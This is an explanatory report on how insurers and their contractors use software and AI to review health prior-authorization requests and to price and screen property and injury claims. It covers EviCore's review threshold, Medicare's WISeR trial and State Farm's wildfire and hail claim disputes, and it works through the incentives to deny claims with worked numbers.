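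In a 2024 survey by state insurance regulators, 37 percent of large health insurers reported using AI for prior authorization and 44 percent for claim adjudication. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* reports that the survey covered 93 companies in 16 states and counted any kind of machine learning as AI. The figures therefore include older predictive software and do not show how many insurers used language models.

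A language model can do several jobs in a review. Suppose a hospital asks an insurer to approve inpatient rehabilitation for a stroke patient and sends 300 pages of records. The model can:

- read the pages, including scanned notes, and pull out the relevant facts
- turn the insurer's coverage criteria into questions, such as whether the patient can tolerate three hours of therapy a day
- look for an answer to each question and mark the criterion as met, unmet or undocumented
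- draft a rationale and recommend approval or further review
- write the letter to the patient

An early mistake carries through to the end. If a note from the second day records one hour of therapy and a note from the sixth day records three, a model that relies on the older note will mark the criterion as unmet. The rationale it drafts may be well written and quote the chart correctly but still reach the wrong result.

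The same software, used differently, could prevent the wrongful denial of the Crohn's patient. When the codes failed to match, a language model could search her chart for any condition on the list, find Crohn's disease and approve the test. Mello and colleagues see such automatic approvals as one of the technology's main benefits, along with more complete requests from doctors and easier appeals. But an insurer could also use the model to look for gaps in the record that justify a denial.

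Outsiders can see little of what insurers have chosen. Fewer than a quarter tell doctors when they have used AI, according to Mello and colleagues, and one large insurer had adopted 1,000 AI tools, too many for meaningful oversight. The government has publicly announced one deployment of its own, a demonstration called WISeR that is testing AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare. In *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, Bair warns that other insurers and state Medicaid programs are likely to copy it if it becomes routine.

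*Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* tested six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on South Korea's official rules for paying for cancer drugs. The researchers wrote 222 cases covering 74 drug regimens for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer. Each regimen had one case in which the patient qualified, one in which the patient did not, and one that could not be decided either way. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 77.9 to 88.7 percent.

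The models correctly classified between 86.5 and 98.6 percent of patients with a definite answer. They did much worse on the 74 undecidable cases, of which the best model recognized 52 and the worst only 33. In the rest, they gave a definite answer that the rules did not support. This matters for claim review because a missing fact should prompt a question to the doctor but can easily become a denial. The cases were shorter and more orderly than a hospital chart, and newer models or a system designed to ask for missing information might do better. An insurer could run the same kind of test on its own rules and files.

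Bias is another possible source of error, since two people with the same policy and the same medical facts should get the same decision. *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction* cites work by Omar and colleagues, who found that language models recommended invasive treatment more often for patients described as Black, LGBTQIA+ or homeless. That study concerned treatment rather than coverage, but the same details could also affect a model's decisions about medical necessity.

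None of this shows whether language models have made insurers' decisions better or worse. Mello and her coauthors wrote that no study had compared denials or wrongful denials in reviews with and without AI, as quoted in the Becker's article *'Risks of supercharged flaws' persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*. Their warnings about wrongful denials are therefore based on known weaknesses of the tools and of human review, not on a measured increase in such denials.

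### Software may approve, only people may deny

Insurers commonly respond to these concerns by promising that software may approve a request on its own but only a medical professional may deny one, as the law already requires of many plans. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93 percent of prior authorization requests between 2019 and 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, so automatic approval could spare most patients a wait.

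By Cigna's account, PxDx already followed this rule, since the software paid the matching claims and a physician signed every denial. An insurer can therefore keep the promise with reviews that last about a second, and the value of the promise depends on what happens to the requests that the software does not approve.

Software that only approves requests can still affect how many valid ones people deny. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 meet the policy's terms. If people review all of them and wrongly deny one valid request in 20, they make 45 wrongful denials. If software instead correctly approves 800 of the valid requests, the same people review the other 200, half of which are valid. At the same error rate, they wrongly deny only five. But if they come to assume that requests the software didn't approve are probably not covered, and deny half of the valid ones,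 they wrongly deny 50.

The error rate will probably rise because the software has already approved the easy cases. The valid requests left over come disproportionately from patients who have unusual conditions or incomplete records, or whose clerk entered the wrong code. The reviewer also knows that the software did not approve these requests, which may influence the decision. The insurer sets the confidence threshold for automatic approval, so it controls how many people's requests go to a reviewer.

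Comparing the software with full human review also makes it look better than it should in some cases. Before 2014, Cigna paid for the nerve test without reviewing any patients, so automatic approval was not new for them, and all of the estimated 17,800 denials were additional.

Software can also influence the decision by preparing the file. If a model's summary of the Crohn's patient's chart reads "fatigue, no qualifying diagnosis found," a reviewer who trusts it has no reason to open the chart. A summary that begins with her bowel disease would lead the same reviewer to approve. Mello and colleagues worry that AI summaries give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer, and that insurers press reviewers to follow the software's recommendations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects in its title among physicians.

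Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-written summary or recommendation to deny. The model's framing would then not influence the reviewer, but reviews would be slower and not necessarily better, because a tired reviewer can also miss a diagnosis in a long record. Alternatively, the model could search for evidence in favor of coverage and give the reviewer the page numbers, without recommending denial. The reviewer could check those pages, but doing so would not reveal evidence the model missed.

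The proposal would also not regulate how long reviewers spend on a request. The Stanford researchers argue for asking insurers how long people spend on the requests they eventually deny, which insurers have not shared. A short average time across all requests could simply mean that the software approved most of them.

### Software that writes appeals

Doctors and patients use language models too. Insurers usually cannot see a patient's full medical record, so they rely on what the doctor's office submits, which staff without clinical training often prepare. A model can pull the relevant facts from the record, draft an explanation of why the patient needs the care, and draft an appeal if the insurer refuses to cover it.

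*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three commercial models on 45 scenarios that physicians had checked. Each model's letters scored above 97 percent on average, and the study detected no invented clinical facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 11.98 points out of 12, mainly because it better anticipated insurers' objections when a policy requires patients to try a cheaper treatment first. The letters were weaker on six categories of administrative content that need information from outside the model, a serious gap because a single missing code can get a claim denied. The test measured the quality of the letters, and no insurer decided any of the requests.

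Patients can get similar help for free. Slashdot's *AI Arms Race Emerging Between Patients and Health Insurers*, a reader's summary of a PBS NewsHour segment, names two tools, Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health. Both turn an uploaded denial letter into a customized appeal. Mello and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how effective AI tools are on either side of these disputes. A convincing test would give one of these tools to a random half of a group of patients with denied claims and compare how many in each half appealed and won.

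Cheaper appeals could change an insurer's calculations even if their arguments were no better. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, described the logic of denying everything and seeing "which ones come back on appeal." That approach saves money only if few denials are appealed. By Cigna's estimate, 100 denials of the nerve test save $13,500. If answering an appeal cost $300, five appeals would cost $1,500 and leave most of the savings, but 45 would use up all of it, even if the insurer won every one. An insurer that also used software to answer appeals could cut that cost and restore the incentive to deny.

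Insurers also object to the billing software that doctors and hospitals use. In *Written Testimony of David Cordani* (2026), Cigna's chief executive told a House committee that providers increasingly use tools, including AI, to bill for as much as possible, which raises spending even when the care stays the same. He has an interest in making this argument, and he didn't measure how much AI contributes. But the vitamin D list shows how it could happen, since a billing tool could easily learn that adding Z79.899 gets a test paid for.

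Tools for choosing which denials to appeal also carry a risk for patients. Mello and colleagues note that they may base their predictions on the insurer's past behavior. If an insurer has always rejected appeals over a certain treatment, the software will rate new ones as hopeless and the hospital may stop filing them, even where the policy covers the treatment. The insurer then has less reason to change its practice.

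## Denial thresholds and contractors paid from savings

An insurer that denies claims to see which ones come back on appeal, as Ron Howrigon described, is betting that few patients will appeal. A short formula gives the value of that bet to the insurer. It also shows why an insurer, or a contractor that shares in the savings, can gain by sending more requests to reviewers without changing the coverage criteria.

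### What a denial is worth

Let V be the amount the insurer would otherwise pay, a the chance that the patient appeals, r the chance that an appeal succeeds, and c the insurer's cost of handling an appeal. A denial can end in three ways:

- With probability 1 − a, nobody appeals and the insurer keeps V.
- With probability a(1 − r), the patient appeals and loses, so the insurer keeps V but spends c.
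- With probability ar, the patient appeals and wins, so the insurer pays V after all and also spends c.

Multiplying each result by its probability and adding them up gives the expected saving:

V(1 − ar) − ac

If a patient whose $10,000 claim is denied has an 11.5 percent chance of appealing and an 80.7 percent chance of winning that appeal (both close to recent rates in Medicare Advantage), the insurer has about a 9.3 percent chance of having to pay the claim (0.115 × 0.807). On average, the denial saves the insurer about $9,072 in claim payments. If each appeal costs the insurer $500, the average appeal cost per denial is $57.50, which reduces the saving to about $9,014. If every patient appealed and won at the same rate, the average saving would fall to $1,430.

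If patients won every appeal against a wrongful denial and lost all the others, a correct denial would save the insurer about $9,940 on average and a wrongful one about $8,790. The difference would be only about $1,150, because most patients never appeal a wrongful denial.

The formula leaves out several costs that could make a denial unprofitable. Where state bad-faith law applies, a court may award damages well beyond the claim. Regulators can fine the company, although Connecticut fined EviCore, which reviews requests for insurers, only $16,000 for more than 77 violations, about $200 each. An employer whose staff complain may hire a different insurer. A patient who goes without treatment may get sicker. If a denial raised the chance of a $100,000 hospital stay by nine percentage points, the added expected cost would cancel nearly all of the saving, unless the patient had changed insurers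 by then.

An incentive to deny claims doesn't prove that an insurer acts on it, but Cigna did estimate that it could save $2.4 million a year by denying nerve tests.

### Moving the review threshold

An insurer can increase denials without asking any reviewer to be stricter. Suppose software scores each request by how likely a reviewer is to approve it. The software automatically approves requests that score above a threshold and sends the rest to nurses and doctors. Raising the threshold sends them more requests, some of which they will deny.

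| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Approved automatically | 8,500 | 7,000 |
| Sent to reviewers | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Denied, if reviewers refuse 20 percent | 300 | 600 |

Denials double even though the policy and written criteria stay the same and only people issue denials. If each request were worth $10,000, the 300 extra denials would save the insurer about $2.7 million at the rates used above.

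Those denials could be correct, because the software may have been approving care that the policy excludes. An insurer that discovers this has a good reason to raise the threshold. But the 1,500 added requests scored higher than the ones people were already reviewing, so careful reviewers should refuse a smaller share of them. If only 100 of the added requests fall outside the policy and reviewers still refuse 300, at least 200 of those denials are wrongful.

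An insurer that cared only about savings would send a request to a reviewer whenever the chance of a denial, multiplied by the saving from a denial, exceeded the cost of the review. At $300 per review and $9,014 saved per denial, it would review any request with more than about a 3.3 percent chance of denial. This is the chance that the reviewer will refuse, whether or not the policy covers the care, and the calculation ignores the harm a wrongful denial does to the patient. Cheaper reviews would lower the threshold further.

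### EviCore

EviCore is the largest of the companies that insurers hire to decide prior authorization requests. Cigna has owned it since 2018, but it also works for competitors such as UnitedHealthcare and Aetna. It handles requests for about 100 million people. An algorithm approves some requests and passes the rest to EviCore's nurses and doctors. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2024 that some insiders called this algorithm "the dial."

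Five former employees said EviCore could adjust how many requests went to review. By their account, the company could review every request with less than a 95 percent chance of approval when it wanted more denials, and only those below 75 percent when it wanted fewer. The software rates requests between those two scores as likely approvals.

EviCore's setting could change for reasons unrelated to whether a policy covers the care. According to former employees, some insurers asked for "high touch" plans that sent more cases to review, and one employee named Aetna and Cigna as examples. Several said that when EviCore wasn't saving enough to justify its contracts, it also changed the setting without telling its clients. It could move the setting the other way when doctors or employers complained about refusals.

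EviCore told insurers they would save $3 for every $1 they spent on its services, and its sales staff boasted of a 15 percent increase in denials. Some insurers pay it a flat fee, while others sign risk contracts that make EviCore responsible for paying the claims. If an insurer spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore holds the cost to $9 million, EviCore keeps the $1 million difference or splits it with the insurer. A former executive said the company really made its money from the risk contracts.

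Cigna, replying for EviCore, said the company uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce paperwork for doctors. EviCore said it bases decisions solely on its guidelines and does not interpret them differently for different clients. According to Cigna, the teams that develop the algorithms and negotiate contracts work separately from the reviewers, and the savings come from better care and less waste. EviCore also said the most common reason for a denial was that doctors left out necessary information.

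All of that could be true and the former employees could still be right about the dial, because keeping reviewers apart from the sales staff does not stop someone else from moving the threshold.

The reporting has less evidence of how the adjustments affected patients. Almost all the former employees spoke anonymously, and ProPublica did not count the denials that followed any particular change. It found that EviCore refused almost 20 percent of requests in Arkansas, in full or in part, compared with about 7 percent in Medicare Advantage in 2022. But EviCore specializes in expensive scans and procedures, so the gap may reflect the kinds of care it reviews. Federal auditors found a narrower failure in 2018. EviCore had not kept its cancer guidelines up to date, which contributed to inappropriate denials for 30 patients, and it retrained its staff.

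A single denial can be hard to judge, as in the case of Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old former welder in Ohio with employer coverage through UnitedHealthcare. EviCore twice refused him a heart catheterization, which generally costs about $3,500, and later approved a stress test costing about $315. Cupp died of cardiac arrest the day after the test. Of four cardiology experts ProPublica consulted, three thought the catheterization was appropriate and one thought the stress test was the better choice. Replacing the catheterization with the stress test saves the insurer about $3,185. Cupp's family sued, but their lawyer dropped the claims against UnitedHealthcare and EviCore. Because ERISA governed his plan, the most the family could have recovered from the insurer was the cost of the treatment.

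Review also discourages some doctors from submitting requests. In 2019, EviCore told Vermont's Medicaid program that radiology requests had fallen by 16 percent and cardiology requests by 38 percent in a little over a year. The company calls this the "sentinel effect." Cigna says it happens because doctors learn the latest evidence and order fewer inappropriate services, while doctors say they give up on legitimate requests because fighting the company takes too much effort. When a doctor doesn't file a request, the insurer saves all of V, and there is no denial to appeal or count.

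### How Medicare pays for WISeR

Doctors in traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely needed advance approval for care before January 2026. That month the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which administers Medicare, began the WISeR trial in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) describes a six-year program in which private technology companies review approval requests, with one company for each region.

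The trial covers 13 kinds of service, including epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, some neck fusions, arthroscopic surgery for arthritic knees and skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds. CMS chose services that already had published Medicare coverage rules and tried to avoid care that would be risky to delay. A doctor may skip the request, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

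CMS has a reasonable case for some kind of review. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they earn more by providing more. Medicare's advisory commission estimated that the program spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. When CMS required prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, an evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

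Medicare pays the regional contractors that normally review its claims for the cost of their work. WISeR's companies instead earn a share of what Medicare does not spend, and nothing for an approval. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records, puts that share at up to 20 percent. For each denial that stands, CMS takes the average claim payment for that service in the region over the previous 12 months and reduces it by the percentage of claims that Medicare's contractors already used to deny. If that percentage is 3, as in CMS's example, a company would earn up to 20 percent of $970, or $194, on a $1,000 service.

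| Contract | Reviewer's gain from denying a $1,000 service | Reviewer's gain if the doctor never asks |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | No direct gain, but savings help to keep the client | Same |
| Risk contract | Up to $1,000, or less if the insurer shares the savings | Same |
| WISeR | Up to $194 | Nothing |

CMS requires a clinician to review every denial. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to speak with another clinician. If the company denies the same doctor's request for the same service for the same patient more than once within 120 days, it is paid only once. If the doctor provides the service anyway and wins an appeal over the unpaid bill, CMS takes back the company's fee. These rules probably restrain wrongful denials better than ordinary appeals do, since a doctor with money at stake is more likely to resubmit than a patient is to appeal.

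CMS also audits decisions and adjusts the companies' pay based on quality. A question-and-answer sheet posted by Warren County, NJ, states that companies in the program will face financial penalties for inappropriate denials. But records that EFF obtained from CMS show that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent.

Suppose a company earns $194 on each of 1,000 denials that stand, or $194,000 in total. If it becomes less careful and loses 10 percent of its pay, it can make up the loss with 112 more denials that stand. The adjustment therefore reduces the profit from a wrongful denial but does not eliminate it. CMS's power to withhold all payment or end the contract is the stronger deterrent, provided its auditors catch the problem.

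CMS has also considered a "gold card" that would exempt doctors who get at least 90 percent of their requests approved. This would spare careful doctors the paperwork, but the company's own decisions would determine who qualifies, and the company would lose a source of fees with each exemption.

### WISeR's first eleven months

The launch went badly. EFF found that Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, had warned CMS about a month before the start that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was. Other companies fell behind. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter. Some had waited as long as 23 days, although the company's agreement called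 for an initial decision within three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all.

CMS told Virtix Health, in Washington State, that its denial patterns raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance. The agency threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments if the company missed the deadlines for fixing its portal. Genzeon took full responsibility for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and said they had not affected its clinical reviews.

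Some of these failures affected patients directly. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, drove two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for an epidural injection in his spine. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that he learned on one trip that he now needed approval and had to return about a month later, for a total of 10 hours on the road. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, cited by Hanson, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two. Hospitals have an interest in ending the program, but CMS's own letters support their complaints about delay.

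The denial figures are harder to interpret. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved, according to EFF. In Texas, 62 percent of requests were approved initially and 84 percent after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis summarized by the sleep medicine association AASM. Human reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed at first, so failing the first stage was weak evidence that Medicare didn't cover the care. Medicare Advantage plans approve about 92 percent of requests nationally, but they review a much wider range of services, while CMS chose WISeR's services because it suspected waste.

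Humata Health, the WISeR contractor for Oklahoma, gives a more favorable figure. Its chief executive told KFF Health News, in a report republished by Local News Matters, that the system gives an "immediate yes" in 88 percent of cases where the clinical data supports approval. The clinical data also supports approval in the other 12 percent. Think Global Health reported that Humata and Cohere Health, the contractor for Texas, referred questions about WISeR's denial data to CMS.

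The best evidence so far of the program's effects concerns how much care patients received. Researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country. According to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), patients in the trial states received 15 percent fewer epidural steroid injections than expected in the first six months, and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other services studied. The declines were largest in the first three months. Backlogs may partly explain this, since an injection postponed from February to May would count as missing at first and be recorded later. Hannah Neprash, the lead author, said the team could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

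The comparison also cannot separate the effect of requiring approval from the effect of paying reviewers out of savings, because CMS introduced both in the same states at the same time. Paying reviewers a flat fee in some states and a share of savings in others would have let researchers measure the difference.

Medicare's total savings may be small. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* predicted a modest effect in the first year, since skin substitutes account for most of the spending on these services and rising prices drive most of the growth in that spending. Prior authorization does not lower prices. The stakes would rise if CMS expanded the program. A June 2025 planning document released to EFF lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulance transport as possible additions, some of which would need urgent decisions.

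Congress has argued over the trial but has not stopped it. In May 2026 its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that the notice announcing WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funding the program, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate rejected an attempt to repeal WISeR in a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). WISeR was still running in early December 2026 under a temporary spending law due to expire on December 11.

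## Software that prices and screens property claims

Home insurers use software for two jobs. Estimating programs calculate what a repair should cost, which largely determines the payment. Screening programs score new claims for signs of fraud or complexity, which determines how closely the insurer examines a claim and how long the owner waits. An estimate that is too low leaves the owner short of money, and a screening error can hurt even an owner who eventually gets the full amount.

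### From a damaged roof to a payment

The data company Verisk sells the dominant estimating program, Xactimate, through its Xactware business. United Policyholders reports that adjusters use Xactware's products on more than half of property claims in the United States and Canada. Contractors use Xactimate too, so the two sides of a dispute often argue over different versions of the same estimate.

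Suppose hail damages a ten-year-old roof on a house that covers 2,147 square feet. The roof rises six inches for every foot it runs, so its sloping surface measures about 2,400 square feet, or 24 squares in roofers' units. (An adjuster who forgot the slope would leave out a tenth of the roof.) The adjuster selects a line item for each task, and the program multiplies each quantity by a price from the list for that region. With invented prices, the estimate might look like this:

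| Line item | Quantity | Unit price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove old shingles | 24 squares | $75 | $1,800 |
| Install new shingles, with 10 percent extra for waste | 26.4 squares | $250 | $6,600 |
| Underlayment | 24 squares | $40 | $960 |
| Ridge cap | 60 feet | $9 | $540 |
| Metal edging | 200 feet | $3.50 | $700 |
| Vents and pipe flashing | 4 | $100 | $400 |
| Gutters | 100 feet | $10 | $1,000 |
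| Total | | | $12,000 |

If the roof is expected to last 20 years, the program subtracts half of the total, $6,000, as depreciation. It then subtracts a $2,000 deductible, and the insurer sends the owner $4,000. If the policy provides replacement cost coverage rather than actual cash value coverage, the insurer pays the $6,000 in depreciation after the repair.

Small changes to the settings have large effects on the payment:

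| Setting | Estimate | Depreciation | First payment | Total after repairs, with replacement cost coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $12,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Price list 10 percent lower | $10,800 | $5,400 | $3,400 | $8,800 |
| Insurer replaces half of the roof | $6,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Insurer replaces only the broken shingles | $1,500 | $750 | $0 | $0 |
| Depreciation applies to materials only | $12,000 | $2,400 | $7,600 | $10,000 |

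The most important decision is whether to repair or replace. Adjusters commonly mark a ten-foot square on each roof slope and count the hail hits inside it, and an insurer may authorize a new slope only above some number, such as eight. Under that rule, a slope with seven hits gets only a few new shingles. But a homeowners policy typically covers "direct physical loss" with no stated minimum number of hits. The rule may be a sensible guide to when a slope has lost its useful life, or it may deny owners coverage they are owed, and the estimate looks equally precise either way.

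The last row assumes that labor makes up 60 percent of the cost. Insurers that depreciate labor argue that the owner bought a finished roof, and that the whole roof has aged. Owners reply that labor not yet performed has not aged. Xactimate lets the user choose whether to depreciate labor. California's claims regulation forbids it. Elsewhere, whether an insurer may do so often depends on the policy's wording, and courts have disagreed about policies that do not settle the point. The Nebraska Supreme Court sided with an insurer in 2017, while the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against State Farm in 2021. In this example, depreciating labor lowers the first payment by $3,600, which matters most to owners who cannot afford to start the work.

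### Where the prices come from

Verisk publishes prices for more than 468 regions of the United States and Canada. Each month it surveys suppliers of labor, materials and equipment more than 20,000 times, and each year it analyzes more than 124 million data points from estimates that insurers used to settle claims. Software then groups similar prices to find a mid-range market price. Jonathon Diego explained at a reinsurer's claims seminar that the largest cluster of similar prices sets the published one (*Xactimate Pricing Manipulation*, 2026), challenging the common belief among claims staff that the program pays the average cost.

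Suppose Verisk collects ten prices for installing a square of shingles, seven close to $250 and three close to $320. The average is about $271, but the largest cluster gives $250. Using the largest cluster protects the price list from a few inflated bids, but it also hides a real rise in costs until enough estimates reflect it.

Some contractors say the process is partly circular. According to an article in the trade magazine Restoration & Remediation, insurers mark their estimates as completed, which releases them for analysis, while contractors usually do not. If the seven estimates at $250 came from adjusters who accepted last month's list price, the new price would partly repeat the old one. The supplier surveys should limit this effect, and contractors can send Verisk their own prices. The article presents one side of the trade and does not measure how far list prices lag behind actual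 costs. A fair test would compare list prices with what owners paid for finished jobs in the same region and month.

Xactware's *Xactimate Pricing Methodology Summary* (2024) describes the company's price list as a basis for the estimator, who decides whether to accept or adjust a price. Users can also create or change any cost. Verisk adds that it does not update every line item every month in every market. An insurer that refuses to depart from the list is therefore making its own decision, even if the adjuster tells the owner that the software set the price.

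Insurers can also have software check each estimate against their own guidelines. Verisk's XactXpert does this and cuts the review from days to minutes, according to FF News' *New Rules Engine from Verisk Powers Transformation in Property Claims Estimation*. The check could catch an estimate that omits underlayment, which would help the owner, or one that pays to replace a roof slope that has only seven hail hits, which would help the insurer. Two insurers with identical policies and price lists but different guidelines could then pay different amounts for the same roof.

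Owners have had mixed success in challenging these choices. Courthouse News' *Farmers Cheats Policyholders By Computer, Class Action Claims* describes a Los Angeles class action in which Michael and Denise Maguire accused Farmers and Xactware of conspiring to use software that undervalued damage. Jamie and Becky Belotti, who had a fire at their Pennsylvania home, objected to Xactimate's labor efficiency setting, which adjusts prices for how much a crew can do in an hour. New-construction prices are lower because crews work faster in an empty new building than around a family's furniture. The Belottis alleged that State Farm used those prices for a repair. Insurance Journal's *State Farm Wins Dismissal of Class Action Over Xactimate Software* (2025) reported that a federal judge dismissed their proposed class action.

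### Colossus and the problem of tuning

Auto insurers faced similar complaints much earlier over Colossus, a program that values injury claims. An adjuster enters the injuries, treatment and lasting impairment, and Colossus converts them into severity points and then into a suggested dollar range. Each insurer sets the dollar values from its own past settlements, which the industry calls tuning.

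Suppose an insurer tunes the program with ten settlements for the same neck injury: $10,000, $12,000, $14,000, $16,000, $18,000, $20,000, $22,000, $24,000, $40,000 and $60,000. They average $23,600. If the insurer leaves out the two largest as unusual, the average falls to $17,000. Every later claimant with that injury would start from a figure 28 percent lower, although no adjuster had treated anyone unfairly. Excluding the two largest would be reasonable if those claimants also had other injuries, so an auditor would need to see the insurer's reasons for excluding each case.

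In October 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to settle a 45-state examination of its use of the Colossus program. Examiners found that Allstate had not tuned the program consistently across its regions, but they did not find that it systematically underpaid claimants. Allstate agreed to tell claimants that it might use the program, to oversee the tuning more closely, to audit its injury claims and to test the program's recommendations against actual settlements.

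Most of these claimants had been injured by Allstate customers, so they were not claiming under their own policies. The regulators' remedy still suits homeowners insurers, because changes to Xactimate's prices, labor settings or depreciation schedules can shift thousands of payments at once, as tuning did.

### Estimates from photographs and aerial images

Until recently an adjuster had to climb onto a roof to measure it. Companies now calculate a roof's area and slope from aerial photographs, and owners can send pictures of the damage from a phone. Verisk advertises AI features for Xactimate, called XactAI, that combine mobile capture, plain-language prompts and recommendations.

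A typical system outlines the roof, divides the images into small patches and runs each patch through a model trained on photographs people labeled, for example as a hail hit or a missing shingle. It then counts the marks and may suggest line items. An error of 5 percent in the measured roof area would change a $12,000 estimate by about $600. Mistakes in damage detection can cause bigger errors when the insurer applies a cutoff to the count.

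Suppose a roof slope has nine real hail hits, the insurer requires eight, and the model finds each hit with 85 percent probability. It finds all nine 23 percent of the time and exactly eight another 37 percent of the time. The slope falls short of the requirement about 40 percent of the time, even though the model is right about most individual hits. False alarms would bring some other slopes up to eight, since blisters and scuffs can look like hail damage. The rate of wrong decisions about slopes matters to the owner, but an insurer omits it if it reports only the share of hits its model finds.

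Researchers have tested aerial damage models mainly for disaster relief. The standard public collection, xBD, contains satellite images of more than 800,000 buildings before and after disasters, with labels running from undamaged to destroyed. The winning entry in a 2019 contest scored about 0.8 on a combined measure where 1 is perfect. Models had much more trouble with the middle grades than with buildings that had burned down. The middle grades also produce most insurance disputes, because a burned-out house is clearly a loss. Newer models and sharper images should do better.

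Smoke damage is even harder to assess from images. Soot, lead and asbestos can make a standing house unsafe without changing how it looks from above, and even an indoor photograph may not show them. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, many disputes were about whether State Farm, California's largest home insurer, had to pay for laboratory testing.

### Wildfire claims in California

The California Department of Insurance examined State Farm's handling of claims from those fires and published the results in May 2026. Its *Accusation, Order to Show Cause, Notice of Penalties, Notice of Hearing* (2026) lists 398 alleged violations in 114 of 220 claim files. No judge or hearing officer has ruled on the allegations. State Farm agreed with many of the individual findings but called them errors in particular files, not a general practice.

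Much of the list concerns late letters and checks with the wrong names on them. A smaller group of findings bears directly on how insurers use estimating software:

- **A missing quantity.** An estimate for vacuuming an attic had a price per square foot but no square footage, so it came to $0. State Farm agreed to measure the attic and pay.
- **One rate for everything.** An adjuster took 15 percent, or $16,792.78, off a household's belongings. That implies about $112,000 of property, but the file recorded no ages or conditions for the items. State Farm agreed with the finding, and the owner chose not to pursue it.
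- **Parts of a house that last as long as the house.** In 21 instances State Farm depreciated components such as foundations, framing, steel reinforcement and wiring. It replied that all physical property has a limited life and that it had followed the owners' rental dwelling policies. The department maintains that such parts do not normally lose value without earlier damage.
- **The labor setting.** State Farm's first draft for a destroyed 1,300-square-foot house used the labor efficiency for remodeling. The company changed it to the one for new construction and stands by the revised figure. Examiners, who put the allowance at about $432 per square foot, consider it too low for the Palisades area after the fire.

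The dispute over framing shows how a software setting can conflict with a regulation. If someone enters a 100-year life for the framing of a 50-year-old house, the program correctly calculates a deduction of half the framing's cost. But if the regulation treats framing as something owners do not normally replace, the deduction should be zero.

Neither side blamed the software for these errors. The attic case is an ordinary slip that a simple automatic check for blank quantities would have caught.

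State Farm called the errors "primarily administrative and procedural," according to the Washington Examiner's *State Farm rejects California’s allegations of mishandling Los Angeles wildfire claims*. California Insider's *California Insurance Regulators Say State Farm Mishandled Wildfire Claims* reports that the company also pointed out that the findings required only about $40,000 in additional payments, against more than $5.7 billion it had paid for the fires. That compares a sample of 220 files with all of the company's fire claims. Examiners recovered $41,914.90, or about $190 per file. At that rate, the total for the 12,301 claims in the groups they sampled would be roughly $2.3 million, still a tiny fraction of $5.7 billion.

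The figure is low, however, because it leaves out unresolved disputes, including all 21 over depreciation, and money State Farm paid before the examiners asked, such as $96,039.53 in lost rent that an adjuster had wrongly deducted from one claim.

Los Angeles County sued State Farm on August 31, 2026. In its *Complaint for Restitution, Civil Penalties, and Injunctive Relief*, the county alleges that the company systematically delayed, denied and minimized payments. The county seeks restitution for policyholders, which the state's action does not. A State Farm spokesperson told Claims Journal that the company "strongly disagrees" with the county's account. *Calif. Insureds Say State Farm's Property Valuation Is Unlawful* (Patti, 2026) reports that a class of California homeowners is challenging how State Farm calculates actual cash value in a separate federal case.

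### Hail claims in Oklahoma

In Oklahoma, the dispute is mainly over when State Farm replaces a roof. Hand (2026) reported on December 3, in *State Farm settles more than 900 lawsuits in Oklahoma*, that the company had settled more than 900 lawsuits by homeowners who said it did not adequately repair or replace their storm-damaged roofs. Its chief executive, Jon Farney, had been facing a compelled deposition. The state attorney general's suit continues. The settlements do not establish that State Farm broke its contracts, since a company may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of hundreds of trials.

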